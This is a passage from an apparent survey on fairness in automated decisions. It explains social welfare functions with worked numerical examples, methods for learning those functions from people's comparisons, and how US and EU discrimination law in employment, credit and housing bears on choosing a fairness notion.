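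The generalized Gini function, which Siddique and colleagues use, has this formula, where u₍₁₎ is the lowest benefit and u₍N₎ the highest:

w₁u₍₁₎ + w₂u₍₂₎ + … + w_N u₍N₎, with w₁ > w₂ > … > w_N > 0

α-fairness converts each benefit before adding:

Σ uᵢ^(1−α) / (1 − α), or Σ log uᵢ when α = 1

At α = 0, this welfare function is the utilitarian sum. At α = 1, it ranks plans exactly as Nash welfare does, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. As α grows without limit, it approaches maximin.

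| Function | (2, 12) | (4, 9) | (5, 5) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 14 | 13 | 10 | (2, 12) |
| Nash welfare | 24 | 36 | 25 | (4, 9) |
| Maximin | 2 | 4 | 5 | (5, 5) |
| Generalized Gini, weights 2/3 and 1/3 | 5.33 | 5.67 | 5 | (4, 9) |
| α-fairness, α = 2 | −0.58 | −0.36 | −0.40 | (4, 9) |

With the last two functions, the choice depends on a parameter. If the Gini weights add up to 1, the programme chooses (2, 12) when the worse-off district's weight is below 0.6, (4, 9) between 0.6 and 0.8, and (5, 5) above 0.8. With α-fairness, the choice changes from (2, 12) to (4, 9) at α ≈ 0.3 and to (5, 5) at α ≈ 3.6. If a researcher reports only that a system "uses the Gini function", readers therefore can't tell which of the three allocations it would choose.

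### What need, equality and merit imply

Answers to the questions about need support maximin, applied to how far each person's need is met. In the first two need questions about fruit, maximising either the utilitarian sum or Nash welfare gives Jones all the grapefruit, a division that hardly anyone chose. Nash welfare can't compensate Smith for a worse metabolism, because it multiplies the two people's benefits. Halving Smith's benefit from every division halves every product, so the ranking of divisions stays the same.

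But maximin favors the worst-off person however much others lose, while respondents did so only up to a point. α-fairness doesn't explain this limit either. One option in the basic version gave Jones 900 milligrams and Smith 750. Under α-fairness, a person prefers 800 each only if their α is above about 7.8, and anyone with so high an α would still choose equal benefit when Smith absorbs only 9.1 milligrams per fruit. The share choosing equal benefit should therefore have stayed at 82%, but it fell to 38%. Different people answered each question, but they came from the same pool of applicants, so chance differences between the groups are unlikely to explain such a large drop.

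When people differ in taste, the surveys support the utilitarian sum, though less clearly, since the division with the largest total never won a majority. This matters for systems such as video streaming, where one user may care more about picture quality than another. If the second user needs the connection to talk to a doctor, the evidence on need applies instead.

A designer should distinguish two versions of equality. Reuel and Ma describe systems that penalise the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the benefits divided by their average. It is 0 for both (5, 5) and (1, 1), so penalising it alone provides no reason to avoid waste. The Gini function always ranks (5, 5) above (1, 1), but it also ranks (5, 12) above (5, 5), which some strict egalitarians would reject.

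If we treat dollars as benefits, these functions select different divisions in the costly version of the 60-country experiment. Maximising the sum gives $6 and $0, maximising Nash welfare gives $3.60 and $1.20, and maximin gives $2 each. The average inequality of 0.417 is close to the 0.5 that Nash welfare would produce, but a mixture of spectators who chose equal pay and spectators who changed nothing could produce the same average, so it doesn't show that the typical spectator agreed with Nash welfare.

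Merit fits none of the five functions as they stand. The luck and merit versions offered the same three pairs of amounts, so any function that looks only at the amounts must give the same answer in both. To take account of merit, the designer has to attach a weight to each person. Reuel and Ma describe one such function, weighted proportional fairness, which researchers have used in recommender systems:

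maximise w₁ log x₁ + w₂ log x₂, with x₁ + x₂ = 1

The best division satisfies w₁/x₁ = w₂/x₂, so each person's share is proportional to their weight. If the weights are repayment rates, this is the split that participants in the lending experiment by Saxena and colleagues tended to prefer.

Siddique and colleagues, however, require a welfare function to be impartial, which means that swapping two people's benefits must not change the result. This rules out weighting people by merit. Impartiality is a sensible requirement for distributing vaccines or data traffic, but in a system that distributes bonuses or paid tasks it would exclude merit, the consideration that mattered most to spectators across the world.

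### Learning a function from comparisons

Few people could name their preferred α, but many could say which of two plans is better. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, show how to work back from such choices to a formula. They assume that the person making the choices has a weighted power mean in mind:

M(u) = (w₁u₁ᵖ + … + w_d u_dᵖ)^(1/p)

Here d is the number of people affected, and the weights add up to 1. With equal weights, p = 1 ranks plans in the same order as the utilitarian sum, p → 0 gives Nash welfare, and p → −∞ gives maximin. For p ≤ 1, the ranking is the same as under α-fairness with α = 1 − p.

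Each comparison narrows the range of p. If a health official gives both districts equal weight and prefers (4, 9) to the other two plans, p must lie between about −2.6 and 0.7. A choice between (4, 9) and a new plan would narrow it further. The learning program tries a grid of values for p, adjusts the weights for each value to fit the recorded choices, and keeps the combination of p and weights that fits best.

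Pardeshi and colleagues prove that this kind of learning needs a manageable number of comparisons. Suppose we know the weights and find the p that best fits n comparisons. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new comparisons exceeds that of the best possible p by at most:

16 × √{[2(log₂ d + 1) log(n + 1) + log(8/δ)] / n}

The number of comparisons needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of d. If the weights are also unknown, it grows roughly as d log d. If a share ρ of the judge's answers are wrong, the number is multiplied by 1/(1 − 2ρ)², so a judge who errs 10% of the time has to make about 1.6 times as many comparisons.

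The guarantee is more useful for showing how the amount of data needed grows than for deciding how much to collect. With 18 people and known weights, keeping the excess error below ten percentage points with 95% confidence would take about four million comparisons. Learning usually takes far fewer comparisons than such worst-case formulas require, but Pardeshi and colleagues did not test their method on real judgments. They took realistic utilities for 18 people involved in an American food-donation service, chose p and the weights themselves, and generated the answers by computer. The estimates of the weights improved with more data. The estimates of p were less reliable when p was negative, because changing p then had little effect on the predicted choices. Negative values favour the worse-off most strongly, so a learned function could predict an official's choices well and still leave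 it unclear how much priority the worst-off should get.

The method also can't return a function outside its family, such as the generalized Gini function. The fruit experiments suggest that a program trained on judgments about need would predict judgments about taste badly, even if the benefits were numerically identical. A hospital using this method should therefore collect comparisons about its own decisions.

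### Choosing among a few finished policies

Designers can also postpone the choice of welfare function. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, compute a small portfolio of policies to cover every p from −∞ to 1. The designer sets a share c, say 90%, and for each p, at least one policy in the portfolio must achieve at least that share of the highest welfare any available policy could reach.

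Kim and colleagues use the power mean with equal weights, so the sum becomes an average. By itself, the vaccination plan (4, 9) achieves 93% of the best average, 100% of the best Nash welfare and 80% of the best minimum, so it is a portfolio of one with c = 80%. Adding (5, 5) raises c to 93%. The plan (2, 12) is then needed only if the total must be the highest possible.

For larger problems, the program starts at a very negative p, where the power mean is almost the same as maximin, and finds the best policy. It then searches for a higher p up to which that policy still reaches the required share, finds the best policy there, and repeats the process until it arrives at p = 1. The size of the portfolio grows at most in proportion to

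ln κ / ln(1/c)

where κ is the largest possible reward divided by the smallest. The number of people affected does not appear in this bound. Raising c from 80% to 90% roughly doubles it.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a simulated taxi that serves four routes, simulated disaster aid for 12 groups of neighbourhoods, and a maternal health programme run by the Indian organisation ARMMAN, where health workers can phone only some of the women each week. They selected from policies they had already trained. No portfolio had more than ten policies:

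| Setting | Policies | Lowest share of best welfare over all p |
|---|---|---|
| Health calls | 1 | 92% |
| Health calls | 2 | 98% |
| Disaster aid | 1 | 71% |
| Disaster aid | 4 | 99.8% |
| Taxi | 3 | 97% |
| Taxi | 8 | 87% |

Seven randomly chosen policies for the health calls reached only 67%. The drop for the taxi shows the limits of the guarantee, which assumes that the program can find the best policy for each p. Learning algorithms often can't, and the taxi portfolio missed its target of 90%. The search can also take a lot of computation. A perfect score for the health calls took seven policies and 69 rounds of optimisation, although a version of the method that needs less computation reached 99% in seven rounds.

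Policies with similar scores can help different people, so the 92% does not show that the choice of welfare function hardly matters for the health calls. Three policies in a portfolio for the same programme differed considerably in how they affected women of different ages and levels of education. The programme's staff, or the women themselves, could compare these effects and choose a policy, which is much easier than choosing a value of p. Nobody in the study asked them to, so whether people would agree on one of the three is unknown.

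### Comparing one person's benefit with another's

Both methods assume that the benefits are positive numbers on a common scale, so that 5 for one person means as much as 5 for another. The choice of function depends on how much of this assumption is true. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) sets out which functions meet some standard conditions in each case, such as treating everyone alike and respecting unanimous preferences. If benefits can't be compared between people, no function meets the conditions, which is Arrow's impossibility theorem. If only gains and losses are comparable, the utilitarian sum remains. If only levels are comparable, so that we can tell who is worse off but not by how much, maximin remains, along with its opposite, which depends only on the best-off person. The full range of power means requires a common unit and a meaningful zero.

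Small changes in the scale can change the decision. Suppose the illnesses in the second district were only half as serious, so the plans are worth (2, 6), (4, 4.5) and (5, 2.5). The sum and maximin switch to the middle plan, while Nash welfare still picks it. Nash welfare is instead sensitive to where zero is set. If we add 20 to every original figure, the sum and maximin keep their choices, but Nash welfare switches to the plan with the highest total, because 22 × 32 is more than 24 × 29.

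Someone therefore has to decide what to count before a survey or algorithm can help. In the disaster simulation, the reward for each group of neighbourhoods was the average of two fractions, one based on its unmet need and the other on its share of all aid. In the food-donation data, researchers had estimated each person's utilities from that person's own comparisons. These comparisons show which recipients a volunteer would rather help, but not whether the volunteer cares more about the decision than a donor does. Pardeshi and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are not fully accurate, and leave the effect of the errors to future work.

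Ordinary people seem less worried by the problem than theorists are. In the belief version of the fruit question, about half of respondents equalised the vitamins each man thought he was getting, even though the men's beliefs were incompatible. Yaari and Bar-Hillel gave the same question to 44 economists and economics graduate students, who had several weeks to think about it, and more than half chose the same division.

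## What discrimination law requires and forbids in each domain

Survey respondents can favor a rule that a bank may not lawfully use. In the experiment by Saxena and colleagues, participants let race affect their lending decisions, which would break federal law if an American bank did it. Discrimination law therefore rules out some options regardless of survey results, and which options it rules out depends on the domain. It rarely specifies which fairness notion a firm should adopt.

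### Unequal treatment and unequal effects

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking rule that harms one group more than others without a good enough reason. The Supreme Court recognised the second kind in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company had required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither had much to do with job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that the requirements were unlawful anyway.

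*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, sets out the three steps of a disparate-impact claim in employment. First, the worker shows that a particular practice causes unequal effects. Second, the employer can show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Third, the worker can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative that would reduce the disparity but that the employer refuses to adopt.

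The first step resembles demographic parity because it usually compares selection rates. But demographic parity has no second step, so the hiring system that selects 50% of group A and 30% of group B violates it even if the employer could defend the system in court by showing that its criteria predict good work. The first two steps together are closer to conditional statistical parity, which compares only people who are alike in legitimate respects. Much of the lawsuit is then about which respects are legitimate. If Duke Power had compared Black and white applicants only among those with diplomas, the comparison would have hidden the effect of the diploma requirement that the Court objected to.

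None of the notions covers the third step, because that step compares one system with another. Suppose a second hiring system finds equally good employees but selects 46% of group A and 38% of group B. This system also violates demographic parity, but its existence could make the first system unlawful. Developers who train dozens of policies and keep one routinely produce such alternatives.

A firm that deletes race from its data and then selects by postcode in order to keep Black applicants out satisfies fairness through unawareness, but it still commits disparate treatment because it discriminates intentionally. Counterfactual fairness is a closer match, since it requires the decision to be the same as it would have been had the person belonged to another group. But its usual form also rules out race's influence through schooling or income. An employer who relies on schooling for genuine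 reasons commits no disparate treatment, although the effects may still give rise to a disparate-impact claim.

European Union law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on a protected ground. It does not require bad intent, and a firm can seldom justify it. In the *Test-Achats* case of 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums where statistics supported the difference. Using an accurate predictor can therefore be unlawful. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. As with disparate impact, courts first compare groups and then assess the reasons for the rule.

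### Employment, credit and housing

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". An executive order cannot repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court, so its effect in each domain depends on the legal source of that liability.

| | Employment | Credit | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|
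| Main federal statute | Title VII of the Civil Rights Act (1964) | Equal Credit Opportunity Act (1974) | Fair Housing Act (1968) |
| Basis for disparate-impact claims | Supreme Court ruling, then an act of Congress in 1991 | Legislative history; no Supreme Court ruling | Supreme Court ruling in 2015 |
| Federal agency's position | Closed charges based on impact alone | Denies that such claims exist | Proposed to withdraw its rules |
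| Four-fifths guideline | Yes, but withdrawal is pending | No | No |

Workers have the strongest legal basis for disparate-impact claims, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII. But they have lost the help of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces it. In September 2025 the EEOC told its offices to close every disparate-impact charge and gave the workers letters allowing them to sue on their own, according to *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a review by the law firm Seyfarth. The Office of Legal Counsel went further in June 2026. It argued that employers need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and that aptitude tests and background checks are presumptively related to the job. That would make the second step very easy for employers. The opinion guides federal agencies, but judges can reject it. Charlotte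 Burrows, a former EEOC chair, takes the opposite view of hiring software. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), she argues that the legal test is still whether a screening tool measures what the job requires.

Credit is the most disputed of the three domains. Under the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the credit statute no longer supports disparate-impact claims. The bureau mainly argues that the statute lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court has found in other statutes. The main counterargument is that a 1976 Senate report left courts and agencies free to consider the effects of a lender's practices and named *Griggs* as a guide. Regulators had relied on that history since 1977. The Supreme Court has never decided the question, and Greenberg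 Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau. The rule took effect on July 21, 2026. On October 29, the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers asked a federal court to overturn it (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). Theirs was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

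In housing, the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to remove its disparate-impact rules, which date from 2013 (HUD, 2026). The Supreme Court's ruling would stand, but Lehman (2026) explains in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* that courts would have to decide claims without the department's test.

The Fair Housing Act also covers home financing, so a mortgage falls under two statutes and a car loan under one. If the CFPB is right that credit law doesn't allow disparate-impact claims, an applicant could still bring one over a mortgage system but not, under federal law, over a car-loan system built on the same data. A researcher who picks one fairness notion for "credit" is therefore treating two legal domains as one.

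The same policy change also affects systems outside these three domains. The Transportation Department withdrew its disparate-impact rule in June (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department withdrew its own in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026).

States have moved the other way. Smith (2026), in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*, reports that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026 saying they would keep enforcing federal and state protections in housing, lending, employment, education and health care. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules for lenders. Romero (2026),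 in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, explains that the association claims the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids. A national lender may have to test for unequal effects in one state while defending, in another, the steps it took to reduce them.

In the EU, the domain determines which groups the law protects. EU directives cover race and sex in employment and in most goods and services, including credit and housing. They cover age, disability, religion and sexual orientation only in employment, although many member states go further. A lender and an employer that adopt the same fairness notion may therefore have to apply it to different groups.

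The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems, such as checking training data for bias and arranging human oversight. These systems include those used for recruitment and for scoring individuals' credit, but not those used to select private tenants. *Fair Job* (Vladimirova, Diemert and Pavone, 2024) points out that targeted job advertising is also included. The Act does not prescribe a fairness notion. Its original text applied these duties from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2, 2027.

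### The four-fifths guideline

In 1978 the EEOC and three other federal bodies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain a rule of thumb for the first step of a disparate-impact claim. If a group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate, agencies generally regard the gap as evidence of adverse impact. The hiring system selects 50% of A and 30% of B, so its ratio is 30/50 = 0.6, which is below 0.8. B would need a rate of at least 40% to meet the threshold.

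An employer with a low ratio can still defend itself by justifying its criteria. The guidelines also tell agencies to consider sample size and statistical significance. If the firm had only ten applicants from each group and hired five from one and three from the other, the ratio would again be 0.6, but chance could easily explain the gap. With 10,000 applicants from each group and hiring rates of 50% and 45%, the ratio would be 0.9, well above the four-fifths threshold, but chance would almost certainly not explain the gap.

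The ratio also gives odd results when rates are very low or very high. Rates of 5% and 3% give the same ratio, 0.6, as rates of 50% and 30%, although the first gap is two percentage points and the second is 20. Rates of 98% and 90% pass easily, even though members of the second group are five times as likely to be turned away.

Narla (2026) notes in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* that the four-fifths rule is a guideline for employment that credit law does not adopt. Researchers still often treat its 0.8 threshold as a general standard. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, describe a relaxed version of demographic parity in which the ratio of acceptance rates must exceed a threshold, often chosen to match the rule. Narla applies 0.8 to data on lending and law schools, but only as a research convention.

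Applying the four-fifths threshold to lending can produce mistakes. Lending models often predict default, so a high rate is bad for the applicant. Suppose a model predicts default for 20% of group A and 30% of group B. The ratio of B to A is 1.5, which passes a careless check that only flags values below 0.8. If the bank approves everyone else, the approval rates are 80% and 70%, and the ratio of B to A is 0.88, which also passes. Dividing the lower default rate by the higher gives 0.67, which fails. All three ratios describe the same decisions. A bank's reported "compliance" with the four-fifths rule therefore tells readers little about its lending and doesn't show whether it has complied with credit law.

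The guideline may not last in employment either. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the EEOC's regulatory agenda projected that the agency would finally rescind the relevant parts of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal had gone to the White House for review by October. Title VII would still require the worker to show an unequal effect, but employers would have no official rule of thumb for measuring it. New York City would still require bias audits of automated hiring tools. The auditors must publish each group's selection rate relative to the highest group's rate, but the city sets no pass mark.

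### Scholars who have rated the notions

Some legal scholars have assessed how well mathematical fairness notions fit the law. In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell sorted these notions by their effect on existing inequality. They call a notion "bias preserving" if a system can satisfy it by reproducing past decisions perfectly, and "bias transforming" if it cannot.

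In the hiring example, a system that copied the assessors' labels exactly would hire 50 people from A and 30 from B. It would violate demographic parity but satisfy equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity, even if the assessors had wrongly failed 12 people from B. Wachter and her co-authors recommend bias-transforming notions. They argue that EU law aims to change unequal conditions as well as to stop new discrimination, so firms that choose a bias-preserving notion may have to justify the disadvantage it leaves in place.

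Vladimirova and colleagues apply similar reasoning to job advertisements. They reject equal opportunity because it preserves existing bias when the system hands out a benefit, and they adopt demographic parity, which they say is consistent with current laws on housing and job advertising. That overstates what the law requires. American housing law forbids discrimination but does not require advertisers to reach every group at the same rate, and a firm can defend an unequal effect if it has a good reason.

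European law also weakens the argument for bias-transforming notions. A firm often cannot reach demographic parity without preferring members of one group, and the Court of Justice allows such preferences only within limits. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a rule that automatically promoted women over equally qualified men in jobs where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule because the employer still considered each man's individual circumstances. An algorithm that adds a fixed bonus for every woman looks more like the rule in *Kalanke*. When the label is a reliable fact, such as whether a borrower repaid, calling equal opportunity "bias preserving" is as much a criticism of the society that produced the fact as of equal opportunity itself.

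An earlier article by the same three scholars, *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), explains why no formula can replace the court's judgment. European judges decide case by case which groups to compare, which people are in a comparable situation and how large a disadvantage is too large. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), for example, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women had the two years' service that Britain required to claim unfair dismissal. The Court of Justice thought this gap did not appear considerable on its face, but added that a smaller one might count if it persisted for a long time, so no single threshold for the size of the gap fits both remarks.

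"Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated" instead proposes a measurement for judges to interpret, called conditional demographic disparity. It starts with a group's share of the people rejected minus its share of the people accepted. In the hiring example, B makes up 70 of the 120 people rejected (58%) and 30 of the 80 hired (37.5%), a disparity of about 21 percentage points. The firm then repeats the calculation among people who are alike in a relevant respect, such as having the same licence, and takes a weighted average of the results. This average informs the court's decision but does not settle it. The firm can still make a disparity disappear by grouping people by a factor it should not use, as Duke Power's diploma requirement shows.

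In *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (2019), Alice Xiang and Inioluwa Deborah Raji reach a compatible conclusion about the United States, arguing that machine learning researchers often borrow legal terms and misunderstand them. For instance, they may call any gap in selection rates "disparate impact", although the legal test also considers the employer's reasons and the search for alternatives. This matters for the proposal by Gajane and colleagues, because a researcher who cites the law to support demographic parity may be citing only the first step of that test.

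The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman defends comparing error rates. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), she argues that predictive parity concerns what to believe about a person, that error rates concern how to treat the person, and that fairness is mainly about treatment. She considers unequal error rates a sign of unfairness but not proof of it.

Brian Hedden replied to this line of thought in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) by imagining people in two rooms, each carrying a coin marked with its exact chance of landing heads. A program reads the mark and predicts heads whenever the chance is above 50%. Nobody could predict better, and the program ignores which room a person is in. But if the rooms contain different mixtures of coins, its error rates will usually differ between them. Hedden concludes that equal error rates cannot be necessary for fairness.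 A lender doesn't know real applicants' exact chances of repaying, so the example doesn't excuse one that makes more errors about a group because its data on that group are poor. It does show that someone must find out why error rates differ before treating the difference as discrimination.

### Policies that use group membership

A reinforcement learning system raises a further legal problem because it may need to know people's groups to treat the groups equally. Suppose a firm wants its hiring policy to reach demographic parity over a year, and so far it has hired 50% of applicants from group A and 30% from group B. To close the gap, the policy can raise the chances of the next applicants from B. Two people with identical files who apply on the same day then have different chances of a job solely because of their group, which looks like disparate treatment even though the aim is parity.

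This is especially risky in American employment, because Title VII has since 1991 forbidden employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs on job-related tests by race or sex. The standard way of achieving equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, sets a separate threshold for each group. If a court regarded the system's score as the result of a test, the employer could not lawfully use that method. The same objection applies to preferred treatment, which gives each group its own decision rule.

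Recent Supreme Court rulings have strengthened this side of the argument. In 2023 the Court ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), it held that majority-group members need no more evidence than anyone else to bring a Title VII claim. That standard applies to a white or male applicant who is rejected because of a parity rule. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a case about electoral districts, it held that courts must apply their most demanding test whenever race plays a role in a government decision.

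Defenders of group-aware systems start from *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters did better than others. The Supreme Court found this unlawful because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable. But the majority accepted that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to be fair to all races. Pauline Kim built on this distinction in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), arguing that removing bias from a model is a way of treating people equally and need not be justified as affirmative action. Hellman adds that race can sometimes help a system interpret other facts more accurately, and that using it this way differs from favouring a race.

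The distinction between designing a test and changing its results fits supervised learning fairly well, because a firm trains and checks the model before using it. Reinforcement learning has no clear break between these stages, because the system revises its policy in response to results. A firm that corrects for bias in training and then freezes the policy can say that it designed a fair test. But if its system shifts towards B whenever B's hiring rate falls behind, the firm is doing something closer to what New Haven did.

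As a compromise, a firm can use group membership only in training. It penalises the system for gaps between groups while it learns, but the finished policy never sees anyone's group, so people with identical files have the same chances. The Office of Legal Counsel would probably still object, because it regards even neutral measures as intentional discrimination when their purpose is to alter racial balance. But for that wider claim it cites Justice Alito's dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a case about a Virginia school. The appeals court in that case had upheld an admissions policy that increased diversity without considering any applicant's race. The Supreme Court also wrote in its 2015 housing decision that authorities may use race-neutral tools to reduce segregation. Training-only use is therefore easier to defend than a group-dependent policy, but it still carries legal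 risk.

Exploration worsens the conflict. Suppose 900 people from A and 100 from B apply each month, and the firm reserves 50 interviews for candidates about whom it is unsure. If it draws the 50 at random from all applicants, about five will come from B, and it will need 20 months to learn about 100 of them. If it reserves half the interviews for each group, it will need only four months. But an applicant from B then has a 25% chance of getting one of these interviews, nine times the 2.8% chance of an applicant from A.

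The firm could say that it is interviewing more applicants from B to learn about the group, not to favour it. It knows little about B, perhaps because it has rarely hired from B, and a few months of extra interviews would let it judge both groups equally well. An applicant from A who missed an interview would answer that discrimination law protects individuals, and that the firm's wish to learn does not make up for the lost interview. The leading cases concern exams, promotions and training places, so lawyers on both sides have to argue by analogy.

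For private employers, the closest analogy on the firm's side is voluntary affirmative action. In *Weber* (1979) and *Johnson* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed temporary plans that corrected clear imbalances in traditionally segregated jobs without shutting out other workers. Both rulings still stand (J. J. Keller, *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans*, 2026). But the EEOC withdrew its guidelines on such plans in June 2026, and employers can no longer defend themselves by saying they relied on the guidelines in good faith (Venable, *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines*, 2026).

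Credit law permits special purpose credit programs, which lend to a class of people who would probably not get loans on ordinary terms. Before the CFPB's 2026 rule, a for-profit lender with a written plan could define that class by a characteristic such as race, so a bank could have tried to fit group-specific exploration into such a program. The 2026 rule adds prohibitions and conditions, and Rouzer reports that it bars some programs designed to address racial disparities.

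A less risky approach is to explore according to uncertainty, as the bandit in Li and colleagues' study did. If the system calculates uncertainty from education and work history alone, it applies the same formula to every applicant, even though people from under-represented groups may benefit more often. If race is also an input, changing an applicant's race can change their chance of an interview, and the same objection applies.

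The federal government has itself asked for group-aware steering in housing advertising. In 2022 the Justice Department settled a lawsuit against Meta, Facebook's owner, over the delivery of housing ads. Meta agreed to build a system that compares the sex and estimated race of the people who have seen an ad with those of the eligible audience, rather than the general population, and adjusts delivery to narrow the difference. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion concerns employment, but its reasoning about racial balance would be hard to reconcile with that settlement.

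Even a firm that only wants to measure its results may lack the data to do so. Outside mortgages, American credit rules generally stop lenders from asking about race or sex, so many lenders must estimate group membership from names and addresses. European data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnic origin. The AI Act allows developers of high-risk systems to process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but this permission does not extend to using a person's ethnicity to decide their case.

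## Rules for getting from domain evidence to a fairness notion

A firm can know the law in its domain, the bias in its labels and the views of its applicants, and still not know which fairness notion to adopt. Several researchers have written procedures for choosing a notion based on the user's answers to questions about the domain. Each procedure uses different facts, and all of them leave much to the user's judgment.

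### A diagram built on thirteen criteria

Makhlouf and colleagues give the most detailed procedure, which starts from 13 criteria. Four concern the label: whether a true outcome exists, whether the recorded outcome is reliable, whether base rates are equal, and whether a legitimate factor explains the difference between groups. Four concern errors: whether precision or recall matters more, whether false positives or false negatives do more harm, how serious mistakes are, and whether the cut-off score is fixed. (Precision is the share of favourable decisions that prove correct, and recall is the share of qualified people the system selects.) Three concern bias: its likely sources, discrimination against combinations of groups, such as Black women, and "masking", in which a prejudiced employer deliberately exploits the notion. The last two are the type of legal claim and whether an official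 standard exists.

The diagram begins with the legal claim. A claim of disparate treatment leads to causal notions such as counterfactual fairness, because the claimant has to show that race or sex influenced the decision. For a claim of disparate impact, the user next considers whether masking or combined discrimination is likely. If either is, the diagram leads to individual fairness, which is harder to game than a group average. If neither is likely and there is an official standard of equality, it leads to demographic parity. If there is no standard and the labels are unreliable, it also leads to demographic parity, or to conditional statistical parity if a legitimate factor explains part of the gap.

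Only users with trustworthy labels reach the questions about errors. Emphasizing recall and false negatives leads to equal opportunity, which Makhlouf and colleagues consider suitable for hiring. Emphasizing precision and false positives leads to predictive parity, which they consider suitable for deciding whom to fire. If the cut-off score often changes, the path leads to calibration or the balance conditions, which cover the whole range of scores. Along each path, some notions are also marked as discouraged and others as forbidden, and the user may adopt any unmarked notion.

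The branch for official standards can mislead American employers. Makhlouf and colleagues describe the four-fifths guideline as making larger gaps illegal, but it is only a rule of thumb. An employer who followed them literally would choose demographic parity before considering labels or errors.

Other questions are hard to answer consistently, even for the people who wrote them. Makhlouf and colleagues say in one passage that precision matters most when predicting child maltreatment, which favours predictive parity. In another, they say that missing a child at risk is worse than flagging one who is safe, but predictive parity does not measure how many at-risk children are missed. For lending, they say that recall matters most, which favours equal opportunity, but later recommend predictive parity because a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. They do warn users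 not to follow the diagram too categorically.

Makhlouf and colleagues also designed their diagram only for single decisions. In one of their examples, 16 of 20 men and 2 of 20 women are qualified, and an employer with nine posts can satisfy equalized odds by hiring eight men and one woman. They worry that repeating this would preserve the gap between men and women into the next generation, but the diagram includes no question about it.

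### The Aequitas fairness tree

*Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) describes a software toolkit for checking models for bias. Data scientists and policymakers who tried an early version complained that it offered many measures but no help in choosing between them, so the team drew up a "fairness tree" with policymakers. Its main question is whether the decision helps or hurts people. If it hurts them, as jail does, the user should compare false positives across groups. If it helps them, as a food subsidy does, the user should compare false negatives. The tree assumes that the decision maker has already settled the basic policy choices, and its main question doesn't address why the groups differ.

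Even when we know which error matters, we can count it in several ways. In *Bias and Fairness*, a later textbook chapter, Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani imagine a court that wrongly jails 10 of the 1,000 people in group A and 30 of the 3,000 in group B. The court has wrongly jailed 1% of each group, and 10% of the prisoners in each group are innocent. But group A has only ten innocent people, so the court has jailed 100% of the innocent people in group A and 1.1% of those in group B.

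The tree's makers have changed their minds about how to measure fairness when help is scarce. In one project, a city could offer support to 150 people out of about 400,000 who had repeatedly been through the criminal justice system. Saleiro and colleagues found that, among those the model left out, 5.6% of Black people and 3.5% of white people went on to reoffend, and they counted this difference as bias in the model. But removing 150 people from 400,000 hardly changes the reoffending rates among the rest, so almost any choice of 150 would have produced the same figures. Rodolfa and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend comparing recall in such cases, although the 2018 paper had rejected the equivalent comparison of false negative rates.

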